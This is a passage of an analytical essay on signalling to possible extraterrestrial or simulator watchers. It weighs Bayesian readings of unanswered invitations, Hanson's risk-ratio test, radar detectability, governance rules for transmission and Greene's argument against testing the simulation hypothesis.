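Vakoch suggested that watchers might stay silent until somebody addressed them deliberately. Brin replied in *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that people had already done so. The Invitation to ETI had used networks that the watchers were supposedly monitoring. Brin himself had written an open letter, made similar demands on radio shows "countless times", and appealed to alien lawyers and charities to defend our rights under any galactic law. Nobody had answered. He concluded that the experiment "has already been tried" and that any watchers who are listening "are refusing the plea".

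This is a good argument against the kind of watcher that follows our media closely and answers any sincere request straight away. Brin's radio appearances also partly meet de Magalhães's objection to the website, because a watcher would not need an internet connection to hear them.

But other watchers might not have received the message or had time to answer. A radio programme broadcast in late 1996 has travelled about 30 light-years, so a reply at the speed of light could have arrived by now only from within about 15 light-years, up from about nine when Brin wrote. A watcher might also have heard Brin's interview but not taken it as a request, since radio interviews are meant for human listeners and reach space only as leakage.

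The experiment has also covered very few kinds of invitation. Tough listed features that might influence a watcher, including the number of people issuing the invitation, the status of their organisation, the tone, the languages and the medium, but acknowledged in 2002 that he had not systematically tested any of them. He wanted bodies such as the United Nations and Unesco to issue their own invitations, but they had shown no interest, so a watcher that would respond only to an official request may never have received one.

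De Magalhães gives three possible explanations for a null result: nobody is listening, watchers are here but did not receive the message, or they received it and chose to ignore it. Only the last would be a refusal, and the lack of a reply cannot show that Brin's condition, "if they are already watching and listening", is met.

### How much silence should change our minds

We can calculate the effect of silence using some invented starting probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no watchers exist, a 5% chance that watchers exist who would reply to an invitation with probability 0.5, and a 5% chance that watchers exist who would never reply. Tough distinguished between watchers who will ignore us whatever we do, those a friendly invitation could persuade, and those waiting for us to be ready. In this example, any who are still waiting count as never replying.

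The overall probability of silence after one invitation is

P(silence) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.975

Bayes' theorem then gives the updated probabilities in the table below. The last column shows what they would be after a very large number of unanswered invitations, if the responsive watchers had an independent 50% chance of replying to each one.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of silence | After one invitation | After very many |
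|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watchers | 90% | 100% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| Watchers who reply half the time | 5% | 50% | 2.6% | practically zero |
| Watchers who never reply | 5% | 100% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Watchers of either kind | 10% | 75% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

One unanswered invitation lowers the chance that watchers exist only slightly, from 10% to about 7.7%. It also raises the chance that any watchers who do exist are the kind that never reply, from a half to two-thirds. This partly justifies Brin's pessimism about watchers, but the more likely explanation for the silence is that there are no watchers.

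Silence would have even less effect if watchers willing to reply had only a 5% chance of receiving the invitation, recognising it and answering in a way that we could authenticate. It would then lower the total from 10% to 9.8%. Thirty years without a reply to the same website is also much weaker evidence than no reply to 30 independent invitations, because a watcher that could not read the site or was not impressed by it in the first year would probably not reply in later years either.

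### Why silence cannot test a hypothesis that predicts it

In the example, an unanswered invitation raises the probability of watchers who never reply from 5% to 5.1%, because responsive watchers have become less likely. The probability that there are no watchers rises in the same proportion, since silence is certain in both cases. Having no watchers therefore remains 18 times as likely as having silent ones, however many invitations go unanswered.

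Adamson's explanation had the same weakness. If alien signals look exactly like noise, a recording of noise is not evidence for or against them. Shuch and Tough compare this to the joke that the Invisible Man must be there because nobody can see him.

Tough wrote in 2002 that a hundred years of fruitless searching would tend to disprove the idea that we are not alone. This is true of civilisations that a search could reveal, but not of watchers who stay hidden. In the example, a century of unanswered invitations would still leave a 5.3% chance that watchers exist. Reducing that chance further would require a different kind of evidence, such as a thorough search for the debris that Crawford thinks even a hidden civilisation might not be able to contain.

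De Magalhães calls his proposal a test of the zoo hypothesis. An authenticated reply would show that somebody had been watching, but silence would settle little. It would be evidence against watchers who respond to invitations, but would not change how likely Ball's permanently silent zookeepers are compared with an empty galaxy. De Magalhães accepts that, for the foreseeable future, a lack of response will not show that nobody is there.

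He suggests transmitting again after important human advances, in case the watchers are waiting for us to reach another milestone. This could be a useful experiment if the organisers named the milestone beforehand and said how much a lack of reply would reduce their belief in watchers. If they chose a new milestone only after each failure, they could always explain the silence.

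## Weighing the possible gain from signalling against the possible harm

De Magalhães compared his invitation to a lottery ticket, but a lottery player risks only the price of the ticket, while critics of METI fear that whoever receives a message might destroy us. The fifth premise of the signalling argument, that a change in a watcher's behaviour would be good for us, therefore depends on how the possible gain compares with the possible harm. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain that many writers skip this comparison and assume whichever outcome matches their own hopes and fears.

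### Hanson's ratio test

In a 2014 debate on Cato Unbound, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a test that needs only two numbers. Let p be the probability that a message causes some civilisation to send us useful information, and G the value of that information. Let q be the probability that the message causes some civilisation to destroy us, and L the size of that loss. If sending the message costs nothing, it pays on average when

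p × G > q × L

Dividing both sides by q × G gives

p / q > L / G

The left side is the chance ratio and the right side is the value ratio. Hanson guesses that the value ratio is at least 1,000 and that the chance ratio is below 100. The expected loss divided by the expected gain is then

(q × L) / (p × G) = (L / G) ÷ (p / q) > 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10

On these guesses, the expected loss is at least ten times the expected gain, and sending the message is a bad idea.

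The test uses the ratio of the chance of help to the chance of destruction, so it does not depend on how likely a response is overall. If the chance of help is 100 in a billion and the chance of destruction is 1 in a billion, the ratio is 100, and it is still 100 if both chances are a thousand times smaller. Doubting that anyone is out there is therefore a reason to care less about the decision, but it does not justify transmitting.

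### Disputes over the two ratios

Hanson asked readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, for their estimates, and one commenter put the value ratio close to 1. The commenter hoped that future medicine would allow an enormously long life, and gave this about a 50% chance. The commenter reasoned that friendly aliens would raise the chance to nearly 100% and hostile ones would cut it to zero, so the gain and the loss would be about equal.

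The same reasoning can apply to humanity. Suppose we have a probability s of surviving in the long run without contact, and alien help would make our survival certain. Destruction would then lower our chance of survival by s, and help would raise it by 1 − s, so the value ratio is s / (1 − s). This is 1 if s is 50%, 9 if s is 90%, and 999 if s is 99.9%. A ratio of 1,000 makes sense only if we are almost sure to survive anyway, or if the help would do little to improve our chances.

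Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that the help could be substantial. Older civilisations might send us statistics on how young ones usually fail, which could help us avoid destroying ourselves. Borisenko expects most of them to be friendly, because cooperating planets can defend one another and interstellar conquest uses more resources than it yields. Borisenko puts the probability of such a civilisation within 100 light-years close to 1, but this estimate rests on an untested theory of interstellar expansion and politics. Borisenko also allows for rare exceptions, such as a young civilisation that attacks anyone it detects.

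Hanson doubts that peace among advanced civilisations would extend to us. In his main essay for Cato Unbound, he argues that humans have learned to pick fewer pointless fights but also to exploit those who cannot fight back. His example is academics who are cordial to their equals but unfairly review the papers of rivals who cannot retaliate. A defensive alliance would have reason to treat its members well, but humans would have little to offer it.

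The information might also be less useful than it sounds. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, point out that medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they lacked the physics and engineering. Wright et al. were responding to a worry that governments might go to war over a monopoly on alien knowledge. They think such a monopoly is highly unlikely and that the danger would come from governments wrongly believing one was possible. Hanson's test leaves out harms of this kind, which fall short of extinction and do not require hostile aliens.

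The gain from signalling includes only help that we could not get by listening, which makes p smaller. Borisenko's plan starts with a search for laser signals at a wavelength of 1,030 nanometres, which a civilisation might send for about a day every decade or so, followed by instructions for replying. If that worked, we would not need to transmit first.

### The cost of the Arecibo radar

Hanson also worried about signals that nobody means for aliens. The loudest came from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which bounced radar off planets and asteroids. He used its running costs to estimate how much risk we should accept from it:

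1. The radar cost about $10 million a year to run and spent about 2% of its time transmitting, so the transmissions cost about $200,000 a year.
2. World income was about $85 trillion a year. The transmissions therefore cost a little over two billionths of world income.
3. Hanson assumed that spending more on radar would bring little extra net value, and that nobody had considered the risk from aliens when deciding how much to spend. The spending is then a rough guide to the value of the transmissions, which comes to a few billionths of world income.
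4. Extinction would cost us at least the whole of world income in every later year. Transmitting indefinitely would therefore be worth at most a few billionths of what extinction would destroy.
5. The radar is a bad deal if using it indefinitely raises the long-run chance that aliens destroy us by even one in a billion.

Hanson thought the figure in the third step was probably too high. The last few dollars spent on radar might return only 20% more than they cost, and the world's survival might be worth at least twice its income. Applying both adjustments to the whole budget would lower the acceptable risk to about one in four billion. He also expected the risk to grow, because a richer world would build more powerful radars.

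The Arecibo telescope collapsed in December 2020, but its past transmissions are still travelling outwards. Other radars remain, including one at Goldstone in California. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013) estimated that Goldstone's radar was detectable over about a tenth of the volume of space that Arecibo's was.

The weakest step is inferring the radar's value from its cost. Whoever funded the radar thought it worth at least its price, but it might be worth far more. If its value were 100 times its cost, the acceptable risk would rise to roughly one in five million, before Hanson's adjustments. Hanson answers that astronomers could learn the same things in other ways, though at a higher cost.

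Radar also helps track asteroids. If it reduced the chance of a civilisation-ending impact by more than one in a billion, this alone could justify a risk of the size Hanson discussed. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that surveys with the Arecibo and Goldstone radars had already found little danger of such an impact for the next several hundred to a thousand years. Later observations mainly concern smaller asteroids, which could devastate a region but not end civilisation.

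### Whether they already know about us

Many supporters of METI think the risk of transmitting is negligible because aliens who could harm us must already know we exist. Vakoch argues on Cato Unbound that any civilisation able to travel here would have much better technology than ours. If radio telescopes kept improving at the rate they have since the 1930s, within three centuries even humans could detect television leakage like ours from 500 light-years away. Shostak (2014), in *Sending Signals Into Space*, likewise argues that anyone with the technology to threaten Earth could detect its leakage.

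A message sent today can never overtake the leakage of earlier decades, so whoever receives it will have had a chance to detect us already. The disagreement is about whether the leakage is strong enough to notice when it arrives. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away a watcher could detect various signals with one square kilometre of radio antennas:

| Transmission | Greatest distance, in light-years | Share of time transmitting |
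|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and the content of television broadcasts | 0.03 | 100% |
| Lone Signal, a METI project | 1.5 | 10% |
| Television carrier wave | 50 | 100% |
| Radar at Yevpatoria in Crimea | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| US military early-warning radar | 60,000 | 10% |
| Goldstone radar | 90,000 | 1% |
| Arecibo radar | 200,000 | 1% |

The radar distances are for narrow tones, which only a watcher in the path of a beam could detect. The figures are also sensitive to assumptions. Sheikh and colleagues, for example, estimated a much longer range for mobile networks and a much shorter one for planetary radar.

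Brin, in *An appraisal of METI Rationalizations*, says that even the radio noise of the 1980s, Earth's loudest decade, faded into the background within half a light-year unless somebody pointed a dish the size of Connecticut at us. The table suggests that this is true of television programmes but not of the carrier wave, the steady tone on which a station transmits them. A watcher 50 light-years away might therefore know that Earth had transmitters without being able to make out what we broadcast.

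Brin's main reply does not depend on these distances. Supporters of METI want their messages to have an effect, and some propose beams that would make Earth many millions of times more visible to their targets. On Cato Unbound, he asks why they are so eager to transmit if we have already been detected. A message that only announces our existence is pointless if everyone who matters already knows about us, and if some do not, it could reveal us to them, so the assurance that it is safe no longer holds.

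This reply works well against a simple announcement but less well against a request, since a watcher who already knows about us may, as Vakoch suggested, be waiting for one. In Hanson's test, p and q are the changes in probability that the message makes:

p = P(help if we send it) − P(help if we do not)

q = P(destruction if we send it) − P(destruction if we do not)

The chance that signalling helps us (p) and the chance that it harms us (q) don't include cases where a watcher would have helped or destroyed us anyway. The argument that aliens already know about us lowers q only if the danger comes from their discovering us. It also lowers p, except for help they would give only if we asked.

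Hanson answered the claim by imagining civilisations that differ in how far away they are, how hard they listen and how lucky they have been. Those that are close, attentive and lucky already know about us, but a powerful message could alert some of the rest. We do not know how many civilisations there are of each kind, so he thinks nobody can be confident that a message would not alert any new ones.

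### Nearby watchers and distant stars

De Magalhães argues that his invitation avoids this danger because watchers who already follow our broadcasts know where we are, and ordinary transmitters would not make Earth more visible from other stars. By contrast, a powerful beam aimed at a distant star could reveal technology on Earth to its inhabitants for the first time.

Careful wording does little to reduce the danger of such a beam. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) describes a message designed not to reveal too much about Earth, in case hostile aliens received it. But anyone who detects a beam can tell which direction it came from, even if they can't read the message.

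An invitation to nearby watchers is still not completely safe, because anything that could change a watcher's mind for the better could also change it for the worse. Hanson imagines status-conscious aliens who would destroy us for speaking more loudly than our position allowed. With his value ratio of 1,000, even the invitation is worthwhile only if it is more than 1,000 times as likely to bring help as destruction. This is easier to believe of a watcher that has known about us for decades and left us alone than of an unknown civilisation just learning about us, but it is still a guess.

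### Haqq-Misra's equations

Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the benefits and harms into a set of equations. The probability that somebody detects a transmission is

p<sub>d</sub> = (V / V<sub>g</sub>) × N × f<sub>d</sub>

where V is the volume of space in which the signal is detectable, V<sub>g</sub> is the volume of the galaxy, N is the number of civilisations and f<sub>d</sub> is the fraction of them with suitable telescopes. Humans can change only V. The average effect of a response is

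⟨M⟩ = p<sub>B</sub> × M<sub>B</sub> + p<sub>H</sub> × M<sub>H</sub>

Here p<sub>B</sub> and p<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities that a response is beneficial or harmful. M<sub>B</sub> is the size of the benefit and M<sub>H</sub>, a negative number, is the size of the harm. Hanson's test amounts to asking whether ⟨M⟩ is above or below zero. The value of a METI project is then

U<sub>M</sub> = p<sub>d</sub> × ⟨M⟩ × Λ + M<sub>M</sub> − M<sub>C</sub>

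where M<sub>M</sub> stands for side benefits such as education and M<sub>C</sub> for the cost.

The factor Λ is 1 if civilisations last long enough for a signal to reach the nearest neighbour, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a civilisation typically lasts 10,000 years. If there are 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy, the nearest would be about 2,500 light-years away, so Λ is 1. If there are only 10, the nearest would be about 15,000 light-years away, so Λ is 0 and a message could bring neither help nor harm before its senders died out.

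Haqq-Misra and colleagues did not try to estimate ⟨M⟩. They concluded that messages less detectable than our radio leakage add no significant risk and may continue for their educational value, but left open whether more powerful ones are justified. Lone Signal, whose transmissions fall in the weaker group, paid for the research and asked for its transmitter to be included in the analysis, though they state that the work was scientifically independent. The project's signal was safe mainly because no one was likely to receive it, since by the paper's figures it would fade before reaching even the nearest star.

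### Can we know in advance whether contact would be good?

In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) goes further and claims to prove that we cannot know whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative until we detect an ETI. He uses a simpler equation, U<sub>M</sub> = p<sub>d</sub>⟨M⟩ − C, in which C is the cost. He then imagines a program that takes in everything we know and tries to work out the sign of ⟨M⟩. To know whether it will ever reach an answer, we would have to know whether it will halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine this for every program. Haqq-Misra concludes that the METI question is undecidable.

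The proof runs in the wrong direction. We could write a program that halts once it has determined whether 91 is prime, but this does not make the question undecidable. To prove his claim, Haqq-Misra would have to show that a method for answering the METI question could also solve the halting problem.

He argues more convincingly, though informally, that thinking alone cannot show us how ETIs would behave, because we have no examples of them. But evidence can change our estimates without settling the matter, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues themselves suggested in 2013 that new telescopes and theoretical work might help. Even detecting an ETI might not settle it, since we could learn little about a distant civilisation's intentions from its waste heat.

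Haqq-Misra offers three policies, each based on a different assumption about ⟨M⟩:

| Policy | Assumption | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | ⟨M⟩ is negative | Do not transmit until a search finds an ETI |
| Assumed benevolence | ⟨M⟩ is zero or positive | Transmit if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| Preliminary neutrality | ⟨M⟩ is zero | Let those who want to search or transmit do so until either succeeds, then suspend transmissions for a global discussion |

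He proposes preliminary neutrality as an alternative to the other two. But setting ⟨M⟩ to zero is also a strong assumption, and not knowing whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative doesn't justify it. It requires the expected benefit and harm to balance exactly. With a value ratio of 1,000, help would have to be exactly 1,000 times as likely as destruction.

Haqq-Misra also argues that a ban on transmitting until we know more could last indefinitely, because we may never learn enough to lift it. Hanson would still wait, because astronomy is progressing quickly and any gain from transmitting is at least decades away. Waiting keeps the choice open, because we cannot recall a signal once we send it. Vakoch replies that delaying a transmission also delays any answer for future generations.

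The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus that the most advanced aliens may be superintelligent machines whose goals conflict with those of biological life, and that even one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. She suggests that we may need to wait to transmit until we have developed our own superintelligence, which could advise us on the danger. Its advice would help only if we could trust it.

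### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that the rewards of believing in God would be so great that even someone who thinks God's existence unlikely should try to believe. Hanson thinks Vakoch makes a similar argument about aliens, that we should transmit because helpful watchers, however unlikely, might give us something of enormous value.

A standard reply to Pascal's wager is that many gods are possible, and they may reward different things. Hanson applies this reply to aliens, some of whom might help only a civilisation that had sensibly kept quiet for a long time. If we have no idea which aliens are more likely, their imagined rewards give us no reason to do one thing rather than another.

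But we may have slight evidence about which response is more likely, and that would be enough to stop the possibilities from cancelling exactly. A rule of answering those who ask for contact is simpler than a rule of rewarding long silence, and Funai's policy in Brazil shows that humans, at least, have adopted something like it. The argument that the possibilities cancel also counts against the fear of transmitting, since one can imagine aliens who would destroy a civilisation for hiding because they took its silence as a sign of hostile plans.

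Pascal's mugging, a related puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, involves finite rewards. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you something far more valuable tomorrow. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, so he promises something worth ten trillion wallets. Handing over your wallet now has an expected return of ten wallets. He can respond to a lower estimate by promising more.

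One answer is that the promise becomes less believable as it grows, perhaps quickly enough to cancel the larger reward. Another is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that a small enough probability never matters. A third is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and many risks that are each too small to count could add up to a serious one.

Hanson's ratio test uses a fairly modest value ratio of 1,000, so it is not a case of Pascal's mugging. That problem appears when we compare the danger with ordinary benefits. Suppose that a message has a one in a trillion chance of causing the deaths of all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 0.008 lives, which the message's educational value might outweigh. If we also count 10<sup>16</sup> people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 lives, and the decision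 then depends on an invented probability and a future population that may never exist.

Ignoring every small or unfamiliar risk would be a mistake. Brin points out that NASA sterilises spacecraft bound for Mars to avoid contaminating it with microbes from Earth, although nobody has an example of such harm. But biologists know how microbes survive and spread, and we can count the craters left by asteroid impacts. We have no comparable evidence for whether the chance that a message destroys us is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A very small probability deserves more weight when evidence supports it than when someone has chosen it to get a particular result from the multiplication. Without such evidence, it makes sense to prefer easy precautions, such as discussing a powerful transmission before sending it.

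### Who may decide for everyone

A transmission that one group sends could affect everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) argues that if each member of a group acts on their own judgement, the group will take a risky step more often than it should, even when every member wants what is best for all. This happens because only one member has to be too optimistic for the step to be taken.

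Suppose that a transmission would do more harm than good and that 20 organisations are able to send it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one transmits is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88%

If the organisations voted and accepted the majority's decision, the probability of a transmission would be less than one in a million. Voting would help much less if they shared mistaken assumptions. Giving each organisation a veto would create the opposite problem. If the transmission were beneficial and each organisation had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there would be an 88% chance that at least one blocked it.

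*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about METI and thinks control is feasible because far fewer people can send powerful signals than can emit carbon dioxide. But Brin expected this to change, writing around 2015 that private groups would be able to send such signals within a decade or two.

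Shostak fears that any discussion would lead to a permanent ban, because people who consider even a tiny chance of extinction will find no level of risk acceptable. Brin answers, in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, that geneticists once suspended risky experiments, agreed on safety procedures and went back to work with little delay. He dates this "Asilomar Process" to the 1990s, but the Asilomar conference was in 1975. The geneticists could test their precautions in a laboratory, which nobody can do with an interstellar message.

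Brin has suggested testing public opinion on transmitting. A few dozen people with no prior views would hear five minutes from each side and vote, then vote again after several hours of teaching. He predicts that most would support transmitting at first and a moratorium by the end, and says that informal polls at two scientific meetings went this way. Such a test would show which arguments persuade people, and the result might depend on who did the teaching.

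### The rules in 2026

No binding rule prevents anyone from sending a message to possible ETIs. The main guidance is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). Under it, researchers who confirm a detection should report it to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and should not reply until consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have decided whether to respond and what to say. The procedure for these consultations does not exist yet, and the declaration leaves it to a separate agreement.

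Under the declaration, researchers who find an ETI should stay silent while the world decides. But a footnote excludes METI before a confirmed detection, so the declaration does not restrict transmitting to ETIs that nobody has found. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls a reply a decision for all of humanity in its press release. The same reasoning seems to apply to a first message, which could have equally serious consequences.

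The academy has considered a wider rule. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the academy's SETI committee adopted the original declaration in 1989 and in 1995 prepared a draft on sending messages. Brin, who helped to write the early protocols, says the second one called for international consultation before any new transmission, and that this call survived for more than ten years. He claims METI supporters then packed a series of meetings to remove it, and he resigned from SETI committees in protest. Vakoch mentions the committee's three votes against such a call but no packed meetings. He suggests that some members found "international discussion" too vague, and that others did not think people who weren't transmitting should write rules for those who might.

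Vakoch still thinks that anyone planning a transmission has a duty to encourage discussion, even if no official body will take part. His examples are a workshop with speakers from six countries and a website where people from more than 70 countries have suggested messages. Both dealt with what to say, whereas Brin wants a debate about whether to send anything. Crawford sees the United Nations as the nearest thing to a global coordinator, but thinks the world lacks the political institutions to make such decisions for humanity.

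De Magalhães could therefore broadcast his invitation without breaking the declaration, though he would still have to follow ordinary broadcasting law. If a watcher answered and experts confirmed the answer was genuine, researchers following the declaration would send no reply until the international consultations had finished.

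## Simulators who do not intervene, and the risk of showing that we suspect them

If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could be watching us even if no other planet has ever had life. Bostrom's 2003 argument is the main reason to take this possibility seriously.

### The simulation argument

A civilisation with advanced computers might run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of its own past and of variations on it. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that one planet-mass computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its power. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) explains that a simulation could leave out distant or tiny objects and fill in details only when somebody looked. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or restart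 from a saved point.

The argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. Suppose that there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original one, and that people in both have the same kinds of experience. Then 99.9% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no obvious reason to think we are among the exceptions. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

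1. Nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Nearly all civilisations that could run many of them choose not to.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument does not establish which one is true. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but generally declines to name a figure.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, think the simulators are more likely to be aliens than our descendants. An alien civilisation that saw no others might simulate many possible ones to estimate how common they are. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, notes that a simulated universe could be smaller than it looks, which would explain why we see nobody else in it.

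Thomas thinks the usual argument for the third statement has a gap. It requires evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, but if we live in a simulation, we have never seen the world where the unsimulated people live. Thomas therefore starts by supposing that our world is the unsimulated one, so that what we know about computers applies to it. Thomas then asks how many simulated people like us we should expect for each unsimulated person.

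In Thomas's example, there is a 90% chance that there are no such simulated people and a 10% chance that there are 100 for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are then at least 10 to 1, or about 91%. The relative weights of the possibilities show why:

| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Nobody runs simulations, and we are unsimulated | 9 |
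| Simulated people are common, and we are unsimulated | 1 |
| Simulated people are common, and we are among them | 100 |

So even someone who thinks simulations of people like us will probably never exist may have to conclude that they are probably in one. But the result depends heavily on the starting guess. If the chance of the 100-to-1 case is one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the expected ratio is 0.1, and the proof guarantees only about a 9% probability of being in a simulation.

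The proof also assumes that we know little else that bears on whether we live in a simulation. We appear to know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. A simulator could save computation by faking most of that, so if we really know it, we have evidence that our world is not a simulation. Thomas tentatively replies that when the odds of a simulation are high, appearances may not be enough to give us this knowledge. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that simulated a world would produce experiences much more fragmented than ours. Simulators might want coherent experiences, but Schwarz asks what entitles us to assume anything about their aims.

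### Why a simulator might leave a simulation alone

Bostrom, who counts simulators among the possible members of the cosmic host, points out that the purpose of a simulation may require them not to interfere, even though they could affect any part of our world. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) describes one such purpose. To find out what caused the First World War, researchers could run a very large number of histories with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If they changed the laws of physics or people's desires partway through, they could no longer use the results to identify the war's causes.

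This non-interference policy avoids the coordination problem of the zoo hypothesis, because a single operator can follow it without anyone else's agreement. But it depends on the simulators being researchers. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, expects that people will create perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations as stories and entertainment, sometimes with themselves as players. Greene answers that research needs many runs while entertainment needs only one or a few, so we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation. A single research project does need more runs than a single entertainment project, but millions of customers who each order one simulation could easily generate more simulations in total than historians do.

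### What a signal could mean to a simulator

Bostrom notes that a simulator would have easy access to all our internal mental states. If it is paying attention, it already knows that some of us suspect it exists, and it would learn nothing new from a message saying so.

A message could still work as a request if the simulator has a rule of answering them. Our suspicions could also affect the simulator by changing what we do. A few thousand people privately wondering about simulators may barely change history, but a laboratory announcing proof that they exist might alter its course.

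Greene and Bostrom both think that philosophical speculation is safe because people in an unsimulated world would invent the same arguments and find them equally convincing. A simulated history therefore stays just as realistic when its inhabitants speculate. By the same reasoning, sending a message to the simulators seems about as safe, since people in an unsimulated world might send one too, although nobody would receive it. Greene's warning is about discoveries that only simulated people could make.

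### Greene's argument against testing

In 2012 a team led by the physicist Martin Savage proposed a test of whether we live in a simulation. If the simulators' computer divides space into a grid, the grid might affect the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, based on the occasional errors that radiation causes in computer memory. If the radiation were in the simulators' world, moving a computer in our world would not change the error rate. But the rate fell sharply in a shielded underground bunker, so the radiation was evidently in our world.

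Greene's case against such tests has seven steps:

1. We may live in an ancestor simulation. Anyone who thinks the test worth running presumably accepts this.
2. A test that finds nothing tells us very little, because simulators could program any observation we might make.
3. A test that succeeds makes our history diverge from that of an unsimulated civilisation.
4. If the simulators are studying how unsimulated history goes, a large divergence ruins their data.
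5. Programmers often end a program that has gone wrong, so the simulators might end ours.
6. The end of our world would be many times worse than the knowledge would be good.
7. It is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly improbable that it would destroy us.

Greene compares the test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A click is only weak evidence that the gun is empty, and if it fires, the player dies and cannot use the result. Futurism reports that in a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, Greene also compared our world to a double-blind drug trial, where patients must not know which treatment they are getting.

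If a single laboratory made the discovery, the simulators might end the whole world, including people who had never heard of the experiment. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Saad applies the curse to people who might try to end a simulation on purpose, for instance because they expected terrible suffering in the future. Even if they were right about the future, acting too soon could be a grave error, since waiting might reveal a better option.

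Greene recommends that scientists consider whether the expected benefit of testing the simulation hypothesis exceeds the risk of termination before they test it. Greene does not think curiosity is a sufficient reason for a test, but does not call for a permanent ban. The model is the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, in which a safety group concluded that the collisions posed no threat. Greene thinks that if the group had found even a 0.001% chance of destruction, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue.

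Greene denies that this is a version of Pascal's wager, because the argument uses finite values and a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. That is a fair defence of the first step. But the evidence for simulators comes from computing, and it gives much less support to the fourth and fifth steps, which are about what would make them stop the simulation. Greene allows that some simulators might be studying what happens when people find out they are simulated. They might also reward us for the discovery, or move us to a paradise when the simulation ends, though Greene compares this last hope to speculative theology.

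Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive test, but doubts that we could design one. Simulators could alter the readings or our memories of them, and human physicists already have methods that remove the kind of grid pattern Savage's team proposed to look for. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Alexander, 2019) makes a similar reply to Greene's article in *The New York Times*. Alexander argues that a monitor that could understand everything in our world would probably read the newspaper too. Greene's argument therefore requires simulators who could notice our discovery but would fail to act on a public warning years in advance.

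### Running our own simulations

Greene thinks that creating ancestor simulations could also be dangerous. If simulated people simulated their own ancestors, and those ancestors did the same, the demand for computing power from the computer in the unsimulated world could grow without limit. The easiest solution would be to end any simulation whose inhabitants were about to start their own. Turchin and colleagues rank excessive demand for computing power as the most probable of ten reasons a simulation might be ended, and its inhabitants' awareness of the simulation as the fifth.

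Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her past life. The program ends any simulation in which Margaret chooses to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original Margaret and −1 if she is a simulated one. Not running it is worth 0. For evidential decision theory, the value of running it is

P(original | runs it) × 1 + P(simulated | runs it) × (−1)

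The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so they will probably make the same choice. If Margaret runs the program, the original probably did too, and there are millions of simulated Margarets for one original. The result is close to −1, so she should not run the program.

Causal decision theory is harder to apply to this case. Under the theory, Margaret should not run the program if she thinks running it is more than 50% likely to end her life. But the more she expects to run it, the more likely she is to be a simulated Margaret, and the more she expects not to, the safer it seems to run it. Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory recommends neither choice.

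Humanity could lose much more than it could gain, which strengthens the case for restraint. Greene concludes that, unless our situation differs from Margaret's in some important way, we should not run ancestor simulations even if we can. If we expect to refrain, and our counterparts in the unsimulated world would refrain for the same reasons, we should believe that we are not in an ancestor simulation. Turchin and colleagues point out that this reasoning is weaker if our simulators are aliens, because some of them may take risks that we would avoid.

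Greene and Bostrom also say that being about to switch on ancestor simulations would be strong evidence that we are in one ourselves. Thomas disagrees. Suppose that the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, and that each of these runs 100 more, which run none:

| Worlds | Simulated | Unsimulated |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 10,100 | 1 |
| Worlds that contain simulations | 100 | 1 |

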